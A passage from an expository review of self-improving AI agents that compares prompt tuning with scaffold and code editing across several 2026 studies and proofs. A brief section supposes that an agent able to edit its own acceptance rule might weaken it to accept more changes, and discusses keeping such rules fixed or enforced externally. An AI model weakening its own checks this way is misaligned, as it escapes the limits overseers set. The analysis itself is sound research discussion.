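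In theory, a prompt can do anything that code can. Ruizhong Qiu and colleagues proved in 2024, in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that it can produce any computation that a computer program can. A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. The theorem says that there is one transformer T of fixed size such that, for every computable function f, some prompt p makes T compute f:

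∃T ∀f ∃p ∀x: T(p, x) = f(x)

T comes first in the formula, so the same network with the same weights must compute every computable function, and only the prompt varies. An ordinary computer works this way too, with one processor running whatever program is in memory. If every prompt counts as a setting of T, then T's reachable set contains all computable functions, and no change to its prompt counts as structural.

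The proof makes several assumptions that real systems do not meet. Qiu and colleagues construct T specifically to execute encoded instructions, so the theorem does not show that training on text produces such a network. The prompts are programs in a special notation, not English. T can also generate as many intermediate steps as the computation requires and access all of them, and its internal numbers become more precise as the computation gets longer.

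A deployed model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The theorem also assumes that memory and running time are available, but in a real agent the scaffold controls both, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues explain in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

Even if a prompt can express a program, the model may not run it reliably. If a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake, it completes n steps correctly with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this probability is about 37 percent for 1,000 steps and 0.005 percent for 10,000. A Python loop will run 10,000 steps with practically no errors. The formula underestimates the reliability of real agents, which notice and correct some of their mistakes, though often only because the scaffold shows them test results.

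Models can also be sensitive to irrelevant text, whereas a comment in a Python script does not affect how the script runs. In another experiment, Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for prompts that would lower a model's score while leaving the task description intact. GEPA added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. GPT-5 Mini's score on a mathematics competition fell from 76 to 10 percent, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the instructions instead of an answer.

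### Comparing prompt edits with code edits

Several experiments have let an optimizer edit the scaffold as well as the prompt. In ADAS, an early example by Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, a meta agent writes whole agent programs, drawing on an archive of earlier designs. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gave a coding agent the source code, scores and full logs of every earlier attempt, and let it rewrite a Python file that controlled a frozen model's prompts, retrieval and memory.

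On three text classification datasets, the scaffold Meta-Harness found reached 48.6 percent on held-out examples. ACE, a hand-designed method that accumulates advice in the prompt, reached 40.9 percent. The Meta-Harness scaffold lists all the possible labels, retrieves a relevant past example for each, and shows pairs of similar examples with different labels. These examples depend on the item the model has to classify, so code has to assemble the prompt for each item.

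Lee and colleagues also compared Meta-Harness with GEPA. On the examples used for the search, Meta-Harness's best result was 56.7 percent and GEPA's was 40.2 percent. Every optimizer in the comparison proposed scaffolds, so it did not test code edits against prompt edits. The gap probably has more to do with feedback, because Meta-Harness's best result was 41.3 percent, about the same as GEPA's, when it had access to code and scores but not logs.

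In *HERO*, Lu, Ossowski and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking. They compared prompt optimizers with Meta-Harness on four benchmarks in which GPT-5 writes a database query or a Python function. They matched the number of rollouts as closely as the methods allowed and averaged the results of three runs. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt.

| Benchmark | Original prompt | GEPA (prompt) | Meta-Harness (scaffold code) |
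|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD-SQL | 59.4 | 62.6 | 58.2 |
| BigCodeBench | 47.9 | 50.1 | 45.3 |
| DSCodeBench | 44.7 | 52.1 | 46.0 |
| CypherBench | 74.0 | 78.7 | 77.0 |

Meta-Harness, which can edit code, did worse than GEPA on all four benchmarks and worse than the original prompt on two. The tasks may not have suited it, because the scaffold has little to control when the model writes one short program. The budget also came from GEPA's settings, which may have favored GEPA. Still, the results count against *Maestro*'s conclusion that reliable agents require optimizing graph and configuration together.

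Another approach is to test an optimized agent's components separately. Lin and colleagues improved a coding agent's score from 69.7 to 77.0 percent on 89 tasks, then added each new component to the original agent on its own. The agent scored 75.3 percent with the new memory, 73.0 with the tools, 71.9 with the forced check and 67.4 with the new system prompt. They conclude that the gain does not come from the prompt. But the prompt lowered the score by only about two tasks, and it had evolved to work with the other components. The memory, which raised the score most, is also text, consisting of twelve written lessons.

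*Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026) used a similar method on agents that find their way through buildings or answer questions about them. For one agent, two edits to how it processed observations added 5.7 and 5.2 points, while the other edits ranged from a loss of 3.6 to a gain of 0.3. For a second agent, an edit from ADAS that added a vote among three samples lowered the score by 7.0 points. For a third, a prompt edit added 1.7 points and a related filter added 0.7, but the difference between the two is well within the noise. What an edit did seems to have mattered more than whether it was text or code.

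*HookEvo* (Huang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison. The task agent was always Qwen3-4B, a small frozen model. Three larger models proposed edits to its scaffold under three levels of permission: rewriting only the text of the instructions, replacing one component at a time, or rewriting the instructions together with code whose parts share information. The table gives average success rates, in percent, on household, database, shopping and command-line tasks.

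| Model proposing the edits | Text only | One component at a time | Text and linked code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.9 | 34.4 | 43.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 37.7 | 36.7 | 43.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38.0 | 41.0 | 64.0 |

Linked code helps when two changes are useful only together. For example, recording what the agent is carrying and adding a later check that reads the record are each useless alone, so an optimizer that tests the two edits separately may reject both. In the household tasks, Sol connected them so that the scaffold could stop the agent from leaving before it had picked up the object it needed. Success rose to 95.4 percent, from 27.2 percent with text edits only.

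The shopping tasks resemble the example of running the tests. With text edits, Sol produced a checklist of product options, and the agent succeeded 34.3 percent of the time. With code edits, it produced a scaffold that could block the purchase until the agent had selected a required option, and the success rate rose to 48.2 percent. On the command-line tasks, however, Sol's best result under the widest permission came from a written rule about what to count.

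The averages depend heavily on one benchmark. Sol gained 68 points on the household tasks between text only and linked code, and an average of about 12 on the other three benchmarks. The task agent is also a small model, which probably follows instructions less reliably than a frontier model would, so enforcing them in code may help it more.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of permission to edit code. In the HookEvo study, the permissions differed by design, but some of the training schedules also differed, and the search that produced the shopping scaffold ran for eighty rounds, while most ran for forty. The results for Sol's linked code are also the highest test averages among the versions measured, and choosing the highest tends to overstate performance. A clean test would keep the optimizer, the proposing model, the training examples, the budget and the selection rule the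 same, change only the permission, and repeat every search several times.

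## The argument that tuning cannot sustain self-improvement

Experiments have not settled how much a system gains from permission to edit code, but there is also an argument that tuning must eventually stop producing improvements, regardless of any one experiment's results. Van Duijn and colleagues give a short version, in which self-modifying agents can keep improving because no static algorithm limits them. The full argument has four premises.

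1. A fixed program has a best setting, so the gains from tuning it shrink and eventually stop.
2. The best setting is not as good as what people want.
3. Editing the code can produce something better than the best setting.
4. The search procedure is itself code, so a system that cannot edit it cannot improve how it improves.

Without the last premise, the argument would show only that code edits can go further than tuning, not that the gains continue. A system with a fixed search procedure might run out of good edits just as it runs out of good settings.

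### Why gains level off

Suppose that a score V measures how good a program is, with higher values better, and that no setting of the program scores above B. Tuning starts from a score of V₀ and gains η₁ in round 1, η₂ in round 2, and so on. The total can never exceed B, so for any number of rounds T

η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T ≤ B − V₀

If an agent solves 60 percent of its tasks at the start and would solve 90 percent with the best setting, tuning can add at most 30 percentage points in total, so at most 30 rounds can gain a full point.

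*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) extends this reasoning to coding agents that revise their own work. Its Stationarity Dichotomy assumes that each round t raises expected quality by at least some positive amount η_t. If quality has a fixed ceiling, the sum above applies and the gains shrink towards zero. If every gain instead stays above some constant c > 0, expected quality after T rounds is at least V₀ + cT, which passes any ceiling once T is large enough. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that self-revision levels off unless the set of edits an agent can reach keeps growing. Growth does not guarantee unlimited improvement, because the gains still add up to a finite total if each new tool helps half as much as the one before.

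The proof is correct, and the researchers checked its algebra with the proof assistant Lean, but it depends only on the score having a maximum and does not use the reachable set. An agent cannot solve more than 100 percent of its tasks, so on that measure its gains shrink to zero even if it rewrites itself without limit. If the score has no maximum, a fixed program may have no best setting. For example, a program that prints the first n digits of π and scores a point for each correct digit always does better with a larger n, at least until the computer runs out of memory. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of a maximum is the difficult one, since an open-ended goal would not have one.

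No model can predict text perfectly, so val_bpb has a lowest possible value above zero. The gains in *autoresearch* will therefore shrink whether the agent may edit all of `train.py` or only the learning rate. Shrinking gains count against tuning only if it levels off at a worse score than editing the whole file does.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also consider a frozen model that can rewrite its scaffold. They assume that rewriting the scaffold can expand what the agent can achieve, but that the model's weights W still cap performance at V*(W), whatever scaffold the model builds. Under these assumptions, the agent eventually levels off at or below V*(W), and only a change to the weights or the architecture can raise this limit. Progress may be uneven before then. For example, an agent stuck on a test that fails at random might write a script to isolate the problem, then use it in later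 rounds to verify fixes it could not check before. Nobody has measured whether either assumption holds.

Their data show that gains shrink but don't establish the cause. They gave an agent four rounds to fix each of 55 real software issues and recorded the share of tests that passed. After the first attempt, the average gain per round fell from 0.097 to 0.036 to 0.033 with Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029 with the stronger Claude Sonnet. But the agent stopped working on an issue once its fix passed, so solved issues added zeros to the later averages and the remaining issues were harder. In 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company, the amount of changed code also fell from commit to commit, but 9,395 sessions from before AI tools show a similar decline.

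Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose a better test but have not run it. The test would keep the model fixed and vary its scaffold, from one without tools to one that lets the model write and keep its own tools. If better scaffolds enlarge the reachable set, the share of issues the model can solve given many attempts should rise.

### How close tuning gets to its ceiling

A limit on what tuning can achieve constrains a system only if the system gets near it, and with fourteen settings it is hard to know whether it has. Ferreira and colleagues divided the range of each of the thirteen numerical settings into five parts, which gives 5¹³ (about 1.2 billion) combinations, and no method visited more than 805 of them.

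A search can also stall well before it finds the best settings, so a plateau is poor evidence that a system has found them. When Ferreira and colleagues restricted a language model to the fourteen settings, it tried only a narrow range of values and lowered val_bpb from about 0.991 to 0.9904. TPE, tuning the same settings with the same amount of training time, reached 0.9768. Both results are averages of three runs.

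Sometimes search within a fixed formulation of a problem can improve the result only slightly. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares systems that use a language model to search for programs. One of its nine mathematical problems was to lower a bound known as the uncertainty inequality, where the best earlier value was 0.3523. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, the open-source system ShinkaEvolve and two very simple baselines all reached 0.3521. One of the baselines just asks the model for many separate programs and keeps the best. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions and was easier to optimize. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482. The reformulation lowered the bound by 0.0039, about twenty times as much as search alone had.

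This is good evidence that a ceiling can be real and low, and that changing the search space can lift results above it, although some of the gain may come from easier optimization. It also complicates the contrast between settings and code. All these systems could already write arbitrary Python programs, but they were limited by the formulation of the problem, which they could not edit. The researchers had to change it for them, so permission to write code does not by itself enlarge the set of possible solutions.

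The same study includes a problem on which most of the systems stopped far below the ceiling. The task was to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in eleven dimensions. ShinkaEvolve and the baselines found arrangements of 402 to 438 spheres, while AlphaEvolve, probably with a larger budget and more expert hints, had found 593. On this problem, a better search helped far more than a larger search space would have. Researchers therefore have to establish for each problem whether the ceiling is too low.

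### Searching and learning in a larger space

Editing code can in principle pass a ceiling, as replacing x with x² did in the curve-fitting example. The best program in a larger space is at least as good as the best in any smaller space it contains. But a search of the larger space may find a worse program, because there are more programs to look through.

Ferreira and colleagues tested this by letting a language model edit anything in `train.py`, including all fourteen settings. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.9770, about the same as TPE's 0.9768 in the smaller space. Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters reached 0.9814, while the version with 0.8 billion parameters made no progress, ending at 0.9910. Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed to produce working code in 87 to 94 percent of its attempts. When the Qwen models could only choose values for the fourteen settings, their size made almost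 no difference. The larger space therefore helped only models that could write good code, and it gave the models of early 2026 no advantage over TPE.

A larger space also makes overfitting easier. A program overfits if it does well on the data used to choose it and worse on new data. Wang and colleagues' theorem about bounded capacity concerns this danger. It assumes that all examples come independently from one unchanging distribution and that errors lie between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the agent accepts a change whenever it can prove, from limited evidence, that the change raises its own measure of utility. At each step the agent chooses from a family of functions. Let G be the union of all the families it could ever reach, and let K be the capacity of G, defined earlier as the number of points it can label in every possible way.

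According to the theorem, G is learnable if and only if K is finite. "Learnable" means that for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough, whatever the distribution.

To see why a finite K is enough, suppose that the agent has m training examples. A standard result says that with probability at least 1 − δ, the training error of every function in G is within

ε = c √((K + log(1/δ)) / m)

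of its true error, where c is a constant. The function with the lowest training error may look better than it is by ε, and the truly best function may look worse than it is by ε, so choosing by training error costs at most 2ε. With more examples, ε goes to zero. Twice the capacity requires roughly twice the data.

For the other direction, suppose K is infinite. Then for any m there are 2m points that G can label in every possible way. If the training examples are drawn uniformly from these points, m examples reveal at most half of the labels. For every way of labelling the rest, G contains a function that also fits the training examples perfectly, so the agent can only guess. This happens for every m, so no number of examples is enough.

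K has to be the capacity of the union, because checking each new family separately can miss infinite capacity. For example, an agent could move through a series of families that each contain a single function and therefore have zero capacity. If nothing limits which function comes next, the union of these families can still have infinite capacity.

Wang and colleagues propose a rule with two conditions for accepting an edit. The new family of functions must lie inside a larger family of limited capacity, fixed before anyone looks at the validation data. The edit must also lower the validation error by at least 2ε_V + τ, where ε_V is the most that validation error can differ from true error, and τ is a safety margin. The old and new measurements can each be wrong by up to ε_V, so the true error falls by at least τ. Because each edit must reduce the true error by this much, the rule also limits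 the number of edits. If the true error starts at 0.30, the best function in the larger family has an error of 0.10, and τ is 0.01, the agent can accept at most (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.01 = 20 edits.

Self-modification under this rule levels off, just as tuning does. This puts the two theoretical results in tension. An agent has to keep enlarging its reachable set to escape a ceiling, but it keeps a general guarantee of learning only if that set has limited capacity. More data can ease the tension because the rule allows more capacity when the agent has more examples, though each amount of data has its own guarantee.

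A system can lose the guarantee without overfitting, however. Wang and colleagues note that large neural networks often do well on new data even where worst-case theory provides no guarantee. They also prove that self-modification can destroy learnability, but for this proof they assume an agent whose utility rewards capacity itself and which can always find an edit that adds capacity without worsening the fit.

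Gideoni and colleagues found some practical evidence of the danger. They tested methods that design scaffolds for competition mathematics and choose among them using only a few noisy evaluations. On new problems, all the chosen scaffolds did worse than a simple majority vote over several answers.

### Bilevel Autoresearch

Qu and Lu's *Bilevel Autoresearch* is the most direct test of the premise about search procedures. It lets a system rewrite the search procedure of an autoresearch loop. The system uses DeepSeek's deepseek-chat model at all three of its levels.

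- The inner loop ran thirty five-minute experiments. In each one, the model proposed new values for some parameters of `train.py`, under the usual keep-or-revert rule.
- After every five experiments, an adjustment step reviewed the results. It could freeze or unfreeze parameters and write a note to guide the next proposals.
- After every ten experiments, a rewriting step called the model four times. The model surveyed search methods from neighbouring fields, chose one that addressed the observed problem, specified how it would fit into the existing code, and wrote it in Python. The system then used the new code if it loaded without an error, which one of the main mechanisms did not.

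Qu and Lu ran four versions of the system three times each. The table shows the change in val_bpb from the unmodified script to the best result.

| Active parts | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner loop alone | −0.009 | −0.008 | −0.011 | −0.009 ± 0.002 |
| Inner loop and adjustment | −0.000 | −0.010 | −0.009 | −0.006 ± 0.006 |
| Inner loop, adjustment and rewriting | −0.065 | −0.011 | −0.058 | −0.045 ± 0.030 |
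| Inner loop and rewriting | −0.001 | −0.063 | −0.039 | −0.034 ± 0.031 |

On average, the full system improved val_bpb five times as much as the inner loop alone. Each of its runs produced a different search mechanism. Run 1 produced tabu search. Run 2 produced a bandit method, which divides trials between parameters that have improved results and parameters that the search has hardly tried. Run 3 produced "orthogonal exploration", which made the model vary different parameters instead of concentrating on one. The prompt suggested fields to look at, such as combinatorial optimization, but no particular mechanism.

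According to the logs, all three runs with the inner loop alone went almost the same way. The model first tried a larger batch (more text per weight update), which failed. It then gained about 0.008 by reducing weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small, and another 0.002 by restricting every layer to nearby text. After that it mostly proposed the same two changes again, and up to 22 proposals in a row were rejected. The adjustment step redirected the model to other parameters, such as learning rates, but it also froze the batch size after the failed increase, so the model could not try a decrease.

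The script needed a smaller batch, and all four runs with large gains cut it from 2¹⁹ tokens to 2¹⁸ or 2¹⁷. Smaller batches allow more updates in five minutes, which apparently matters more on the consumer graphics card Qu and Lu used than on the H100. They believe tabu search and orthogonal exploration helped by pushing the model away from its habitual proposals.

That explanation is plausible, but three runs per version are too few to establish it. A run either found the smaller batch and gained at least 0.039, or missed it and gained at most 0.011. The standard deviation of 0.030 mostly reflects this split, so it is better to compare how many runs found the smaller batch. Two of the three runs with the full system did, and none of the three with the inner loop alone. If two of the six runs would have found it whichever version they used, the probability that both were full-system runs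 would be one in five.

The three runs with rewriting but no adjustment weaken the case further. Two of them found the smaller batch, but Qu and Lu report that the system never successfully applied or validated the new code in any of the three. If so, they were effectively three more runs of the inner loop alone, and the inner loop would have found the smaller batch in two runs out of six.

The unmodified script's val_bpb also varied between runs, from 1.094 to 1.114, because the data order and starting weights were random. Qu and Lu compared each run with its own baseline, but an unlucky baseline can make the rest of a run look like progress. The range of 0.020 is more than twice the inner loop's average gain, so the difference between −0.009 and −0.006 is too small to distinguish from noise. Gains of about 0.06 are three times the range, so the smaller batch almost certainly helped.

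The inner loop only tuned the training script, and batch size was one of the script's parameters, so the better configurations were already reachable. Where the new code helped, it improved the search without raising the best performance the script could achieve.

Finding a smaller batch did not require new search code either. In the space that Ferreira and colleagues defined, random search would choose 2¹⁸ tokens or fewer in about two in five trials. In one of their runs that combined CMA-ES with a language model, CMA-ES proposed 133,143 tokens, close to 2¹⁷. Even the adjustment step in Qu and Lu's system could have produced a note suggesting smaller batches. Comparing the new mechanisms with random search or TPE on the same graphics card would show whether they outperform standard methods or only a language model that keeps repeating itself.

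### Search procedures written as text

A system can improve its search procedure without editing code. In *FreeEvolve*, Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code a text file of instructions on how to improve other agents. Claude Code decided which tasks to test, how often to repeat a measurement, which versions to pursue and when to stop. A second copy of Claude Code then revised the instructions and judged each revision by the agents it produced in complete runs.

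With the original handwritten instructions, Claude Code improved a new agent by at most 1.1 points on any of four benchmarks. The revised instructions raised scores by a further 6.9 points on average. They also did better on all four benchmarks than instructions that a language model had rewritten without seeing any results, so the gain came from experience and not just from better wording. Instructions learned on conversation tasks also helped on abstract puzzles, where the agent solved 64.3 percent, up from 55.4 percent without any improvement.

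These results support the idea that a system can get better at improving more convincingly than *Bilevel Autoresearch* does, because the gains carried over to new agents and tasks. They also count against the claim that this requires editing code. However, Kong and colleagues ran each search only once and repeated only the final evaluation. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, GEPA, whose search loop is fixed, averaged 84.7 percent, compared with 82.5 percent for their method.

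*Organon* (2026) describes an agent that revises its own search while it works on programming and mathematics problems. In seven runs, all the progress came after the first revision. But the agent typically made that revision after only four attempts, so the original search had little time to succeed. Some revisions came just before the end of a long plateau. On a problem of packing circles into a square, for instance, the score had risen by less than 0.0001 in 17 attempts when the agent revised its search to pass its best arrangement on to later attempts. The timing suggests that the revisions helped, but progress might have resumed without them.

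Gideoni and colleagues found little benefit from a more sophisticated search. Their simplest baseline matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine mathematical problems, and a baseline that also showed the model some earlier programs did so on six. These results may differ from those of *FreeEvolve* because a better search helps a system that is stuck well below its ceiling, but can't improve results once every method has reached the ceiling, as happened with the uncertainty inequality.

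### The part that stays fixed

A system that edits its search procedure still leaves something unedited. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) points out that a loop for improving agents' scaffolds is itself a scaffold, which engineers designed and which never changes. The paper proposes another agent to optimize the loop, but that agent needs a procedure too. In *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026), a meta-agent can change how a search selects candidates, modifies them and reports feedback, but only within a fixed two-phase cycle. *FreeEvolve* keeps the goal, the evaluation rules and the resource limits fixed, and the copy of Claude Code that revises the instructions works from an unrevised version of them. *Hyperagents* (2026) goes further and makes the meta agent itself editable.

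One could object that any such system is a fixed program with its editable code as a setting, like the program whose only setting is Python source, and so must level off for the same reason as tuning. This is formally correct, but it matters little if the fixed part, such as a Python interpreter, rules out almost nothing. A fixed evaluator is a more serious limit because the system keeps only changes that raise the score, even if other changes would be more useful in the long run.

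Removing that limit could also undermine Wang and colleagues' guarantee, which holds only if the rule for accepting edits stays in force. An agent that could edit the rule might weaken it, because a weaker rule would accept more changes that raise the agent's utility. Wang and colleagues suggest making the rule unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every edit to the rule to preserve the same limit on capacity. The last option needs a further check on those edits, and they do not claim to have solved the resulting regress.

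## How much improvement comes from structure and how much from tuning

Tuning can hit a ceiling in theory, but the proofs don't show how much of the improvement in real systems comes from getting past one. Three experiments from 2026 were designed to measure this, and their main results conflict. In one, changes to the architecture produced 81 percent of the gain on English text but did more harm than good on molecules. In another, architecture explained 94 percent of the variation in results. In the third, TPE did as well as a language model that could rewrite the entire training script. Much of the conflict arises because the studies counted different things as structure.

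### Splitting a gain between architecture and settings

Wijaya's experiment comes closest to a direct measurement, because the same agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, worked under two sets of rules. Each search consisted of about a hundred five-minute experiments and used the keep-or-revert rule of *autoresearch*. Without restrictions, the agent could edit anything in `train.py`, including the hyperparameters. Under the restricted rules, it could change only learning rates, batch size, weight decay, the warm-up schedule and other optimizer settings. The two baselines were a single run of the unmodified script and a search that trained a hundred architectures, drawn at random from a list, with default hyperparameters.

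Wijaya did this for drug-like molecules, proteins and English web text. The molecules were in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a string of characters. The study included 3,106 training runs, with models of roughly 8.6 million parameters. The table gives the best val_bpb that each search reached, averaged over three to five searches. Scores on different kinds of data are not comparable.

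| Data | Unmodified script | Restricted agent | Random architectures | Unrestricted agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 0.5961 | 0.5806 | 0.5914 | 0.5858 |
| Proteins | 3.9767 | 3.9761 | 3.9707 | 3.9669 |
| English text | 1.1528 | 1.1470 | 1.1301 | 1.1228 |

Let D be the score of the unmodified script, H the score of the restricted agent and A the score of the unrestricted agent. Wijaya divides the total gain, D − A, into two parts:

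tuning = D − H
architecture = H − A

On English text, the total gain is 0.030, of which tuning provides 0.006 (19 percent) and architecture 0.024 (81 percent). On molecules, the agent restricted to tuning beat the unrestricted one, so tuning accounts for 151 percent of the gain and architecture for −51 percent.

Within its limited scope, the English result is solid. All five unrestricted searches beat all three restricted ones. The worst unrestricted search ended at 1.1314, and the best restricted search ended at 1.1462.

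The result on molecules is weaker than it looks. The three restricted searches ended between 0.5801 and 0.5810, while the five unrestricted ones ended between 0.5808 and 0.5918. After correction for the number of tests, the difference in final score is not significant (p = 0.246). The study's summary gives p = 0.001 for the claim that tuning beats the full search, but that value comes from comparing tuning with the unmodified script. The restricted agent did better on a measure that averages the best score so far over the whole search (p = 0.015). It reached good results sooner and more reliably, but there is little evidence that it would always end up ahead.

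Wijaya suggests that the default architecture was already close to the best one for molecules, so structural experiments wasted the budget. This is somewhat doubtful, since the random architectures improved the score by 0.0047 without any tuning. Tuning the settings may simply improve the score more than changing the architecture does. The restricted agent gained 0.0155 from tuning, and an agent that divides a hundred experiments between settings and architecture has fewer left for the settings.

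For proteins, architecture accounts for 94 percent of the gain in the calculation, but that figure depends on one bad search. The best score in one of the three restricted searches was 3.9901, worse than the unmodified script's 3.9767. A search that starts from that script and keeps only improvements should not end with a worse score, so scores on this data probably vary from run to run by more than the gain of 0.0098. Without that search, architecture's share falls to 23 percent. Wijaya rightly treats the protein result as inconclusive.

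Two weaknesses affect all three kinds of data. The starting score D comes from one run, while each search reports the best of about a hundred, and the best of a hundred noisy scores is likely to beat a single score even if nothing has improved. Five minutes is also a short time to judge an architecture. When Wijaya trained twenty random architectures on molecules for two hours each, their ranking correlated only moderately with the five-minute ranking (rank correlation 0.54).

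### Random choices from a short list

The column for random architectures changes how the 81 percent should be interpreted. On English text, choosing architectures at random from a list of options improved the score from 1.1528 to 1.1301, which is 76 percent of the unrestricted agent's gain. The list covered depths from 3 to 8 layers, a range of widths, 2 to 8 attention heads, four activation functions and two attention patterns. Once these options are listed, choosing among them is tuning. TPE could have searched the same list, probably more efficiently than random draws.

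That leaves 0.0073 for everything else the unrestricted agent did, including adding structures that were not on the list, such as gated layers, and changing learning rates and other hyperparameters. Since the restricted agent gained 0.0058 from hyperparameters alone, new structures may have contributed very little. However, the gains may not simply add, and a new structure might have helped only because the agent tuned the script around it. Even so, one of the five unrestricted searches did worse than all three random ones, and Wijaya found no significant difference between agent and random choice on English text.

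Some of the gain may come just from a better model size. The original script trains a model of about 50 million parameters on an H100. Wijaya shrank it by hand for a slower processor and deliberately left the other design choices unchanged. Depth and width together set the size of a network, so a random draw of the two could easily produce a size that learns more in five minutes.

Wijaya also tested whether the changes found on one kind of data work on another. All 41 counted as working because each made the score less than 1 percent worse. That threshold is too generous for the result to be strong evidence that good architectures are universal. The total gain was 2.6 percent on English text, 1.7 percent on molecules and 0.25 percent on proteins, so a change could lose the whole gain on proteins and still pass. The best protein architecture made the score on English text 0.8 percent worse,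 which is nearly a third of the total gain there.

### Tuning against code editing

Ferreira and colleagues included depth and the attention pattern among their fourteen settings, so their tuning methods could make changes that Wijaya's restricted agent could not. They compared nine methods, each with 24 hours of training time and three repeats. Four were classical: random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC, which predicts the score of a new combination from past trials. Two were versions of LLAMBO, in which a language model makes such predictions. Two more were agents in the style of *autoresearch*, one limited to the fourteen settings and one free to edit the code. The ninth was their own method, Centaur.

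The difference of 0.0002 between TPE (0.9768) and code editing with Claude Opus 4.6 (0.9770) is far too small to mean anything. *AutoScientists* reran the same script on this task with different random seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.001 in val_bpb, five times the difference. Whole searches vary even more, with standard deviations in later runs of 0.0019 for TPE and 0.0032 for code editing. Reliably detecting a true difference of 0.0002 would therefore take more than 2,500 searches with each method.

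The agent limited to fourteen settings reached 0.9904, but it also ran on a much smaller model, Qwen3.5. Because the comparison changed both the model and its access to the code, the result doesn't show whether a language model needs that access.

Ferreira and colleagues have since run more repeats and tried newer models, which allows a fairer comparison. Each row of the table uses a single model. The scores are averages of five runs, or eight for Centaur with Opus 4.6.

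| Model | Fourteen settings only | Free to edit the code | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9757 | 0.9753 | 0.9738 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9764 | 0.9800 | 0.9780 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.9752 | 0.9790 | 0.9764 |

TPE averaged 0.9755 over eight runs. A strong model limited to the fourteen settings therefore does about as well as TPE, and the poor result of 0.9904 was specific to Qwen. Permission to edit the code made no difference to Opus 4.6. It seems to have hurt the other two models, by 0.0036 and 0.0038 (about 1.6 and 2.4 standard errors), though neither difference is conclusive with five runs.

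The test put code editing at a disadvantage in some ways. The model had to return the complete new script in a single reply, without tools to look things up or check its work. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 also ran with extended reasoning switched off, which probably matters more for writing a new component than for choosing a learning rate. An agent that can debug its code before starting a five-minute training run might do better.

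### Centaur

Centaur, which combines CMA-ES with a language model, has the best average in the benchmark. Ferreira and colleagues combined the two because CMA-ES has no built-in knowledge of neural networks, while language models lose track of earlier results over hundreds of trials. CMA-ES summarizes those results in its mean m, step size σ and covariance matrix C, which Centaur passes to the language model.

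1. CMA-ES draws a combination of settings from its current distribution, N(m, σ²C).
2. In about 70 percent of trials, the program runs this combination as it is.
3. In the other 30 percent, the program gives the language model m, σ and C, the five best combinations so far and the last twenty trials. The model can accept the proposal from CMA-ES or replace it.
4. The program trains the small network with the chosen settings and records val_bpb.

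In practice, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model replaced every proposal it received from CMA-ES, and the 0.8-billion version replaced 95 percent. In trial 136 of one run, CMA-ES proposed letting every layer attend to distant text, with a total batch of 133,143 tokens. The model restricted all the layers to nearby text, which saves memory, and rounded the batch to 131,072, a power of two that suits the hardware. It also raised one of the learning rates from 0.208 to 0.3. The result was the best so far in that run.

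The model's contribution is less clear. In the same run, it chose the settings for 88 of 275 trials and produced 6 of the 24 improvements, or about 7 per hundred trials, compared with nearly 10 for CMA-ES. Centaur was much more consistent than CMA-ES alone, with a standard deviation of 0.0005 instead of 0.0036. Ferreira and colleagues think the model's suggestions keep an unlucky run from drifting, but three runs are too few to be sure. When the 27-billion-parameter model was given more control and chose 80 percent of the trials, the score worsened to 0.9902.

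Centaur's lead over TPE is also doubtful. With the Qwen models it scored 0.9766 and 0.9763, practically the same as TPE in the first set of runs. It scored clearly lower only with Opus 4.6, at 0.9739. After eight runs, the comparison with TPE had a one-sided p-value of 0.055, the lowest of nine such comparisons. If all nine methods were as good as TPE and the tests were independent, at least one would have a p-value that low about 40 percent of the time. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, Centaur did slightly worse than TPE.

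Even if the lead is real, it is not a gain from structure, because Centaur chooses values for the same fourteen settings as TPE.

### What 94 percent of the variance means

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, based on a much larger study. Two agents, running Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 10,469 experiments in 27 days on up to sixteen H100s. The task was to recognize collisions and near misses in dashcam videos. In each experiment, a frozen, pretrained network called the backbone turned the video into lists of numbers. A smaller trainable network, the temporal encoder, combined these over time, and a pooling step reduced them to one list for the final decision. The agents chose from six backbones, five encoders and four kinds of pooling, and set the loss and the training hyperparameters.

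The score was average precision, or AP. It is 1 if the model ranks every collision above every harmless clip, and about 0.5 for guessing on this balanced data. Li grouped the experiments by backbone and encoder and calculated

η² = (variation between groups) / (total variation)

The result was 0.94, so differences between architectures account for 94 percent of the variation in AP, and hyperparameter differences within an architecture account for the other 6 percent. Li concludes that the agents were doing genuine architecture search.

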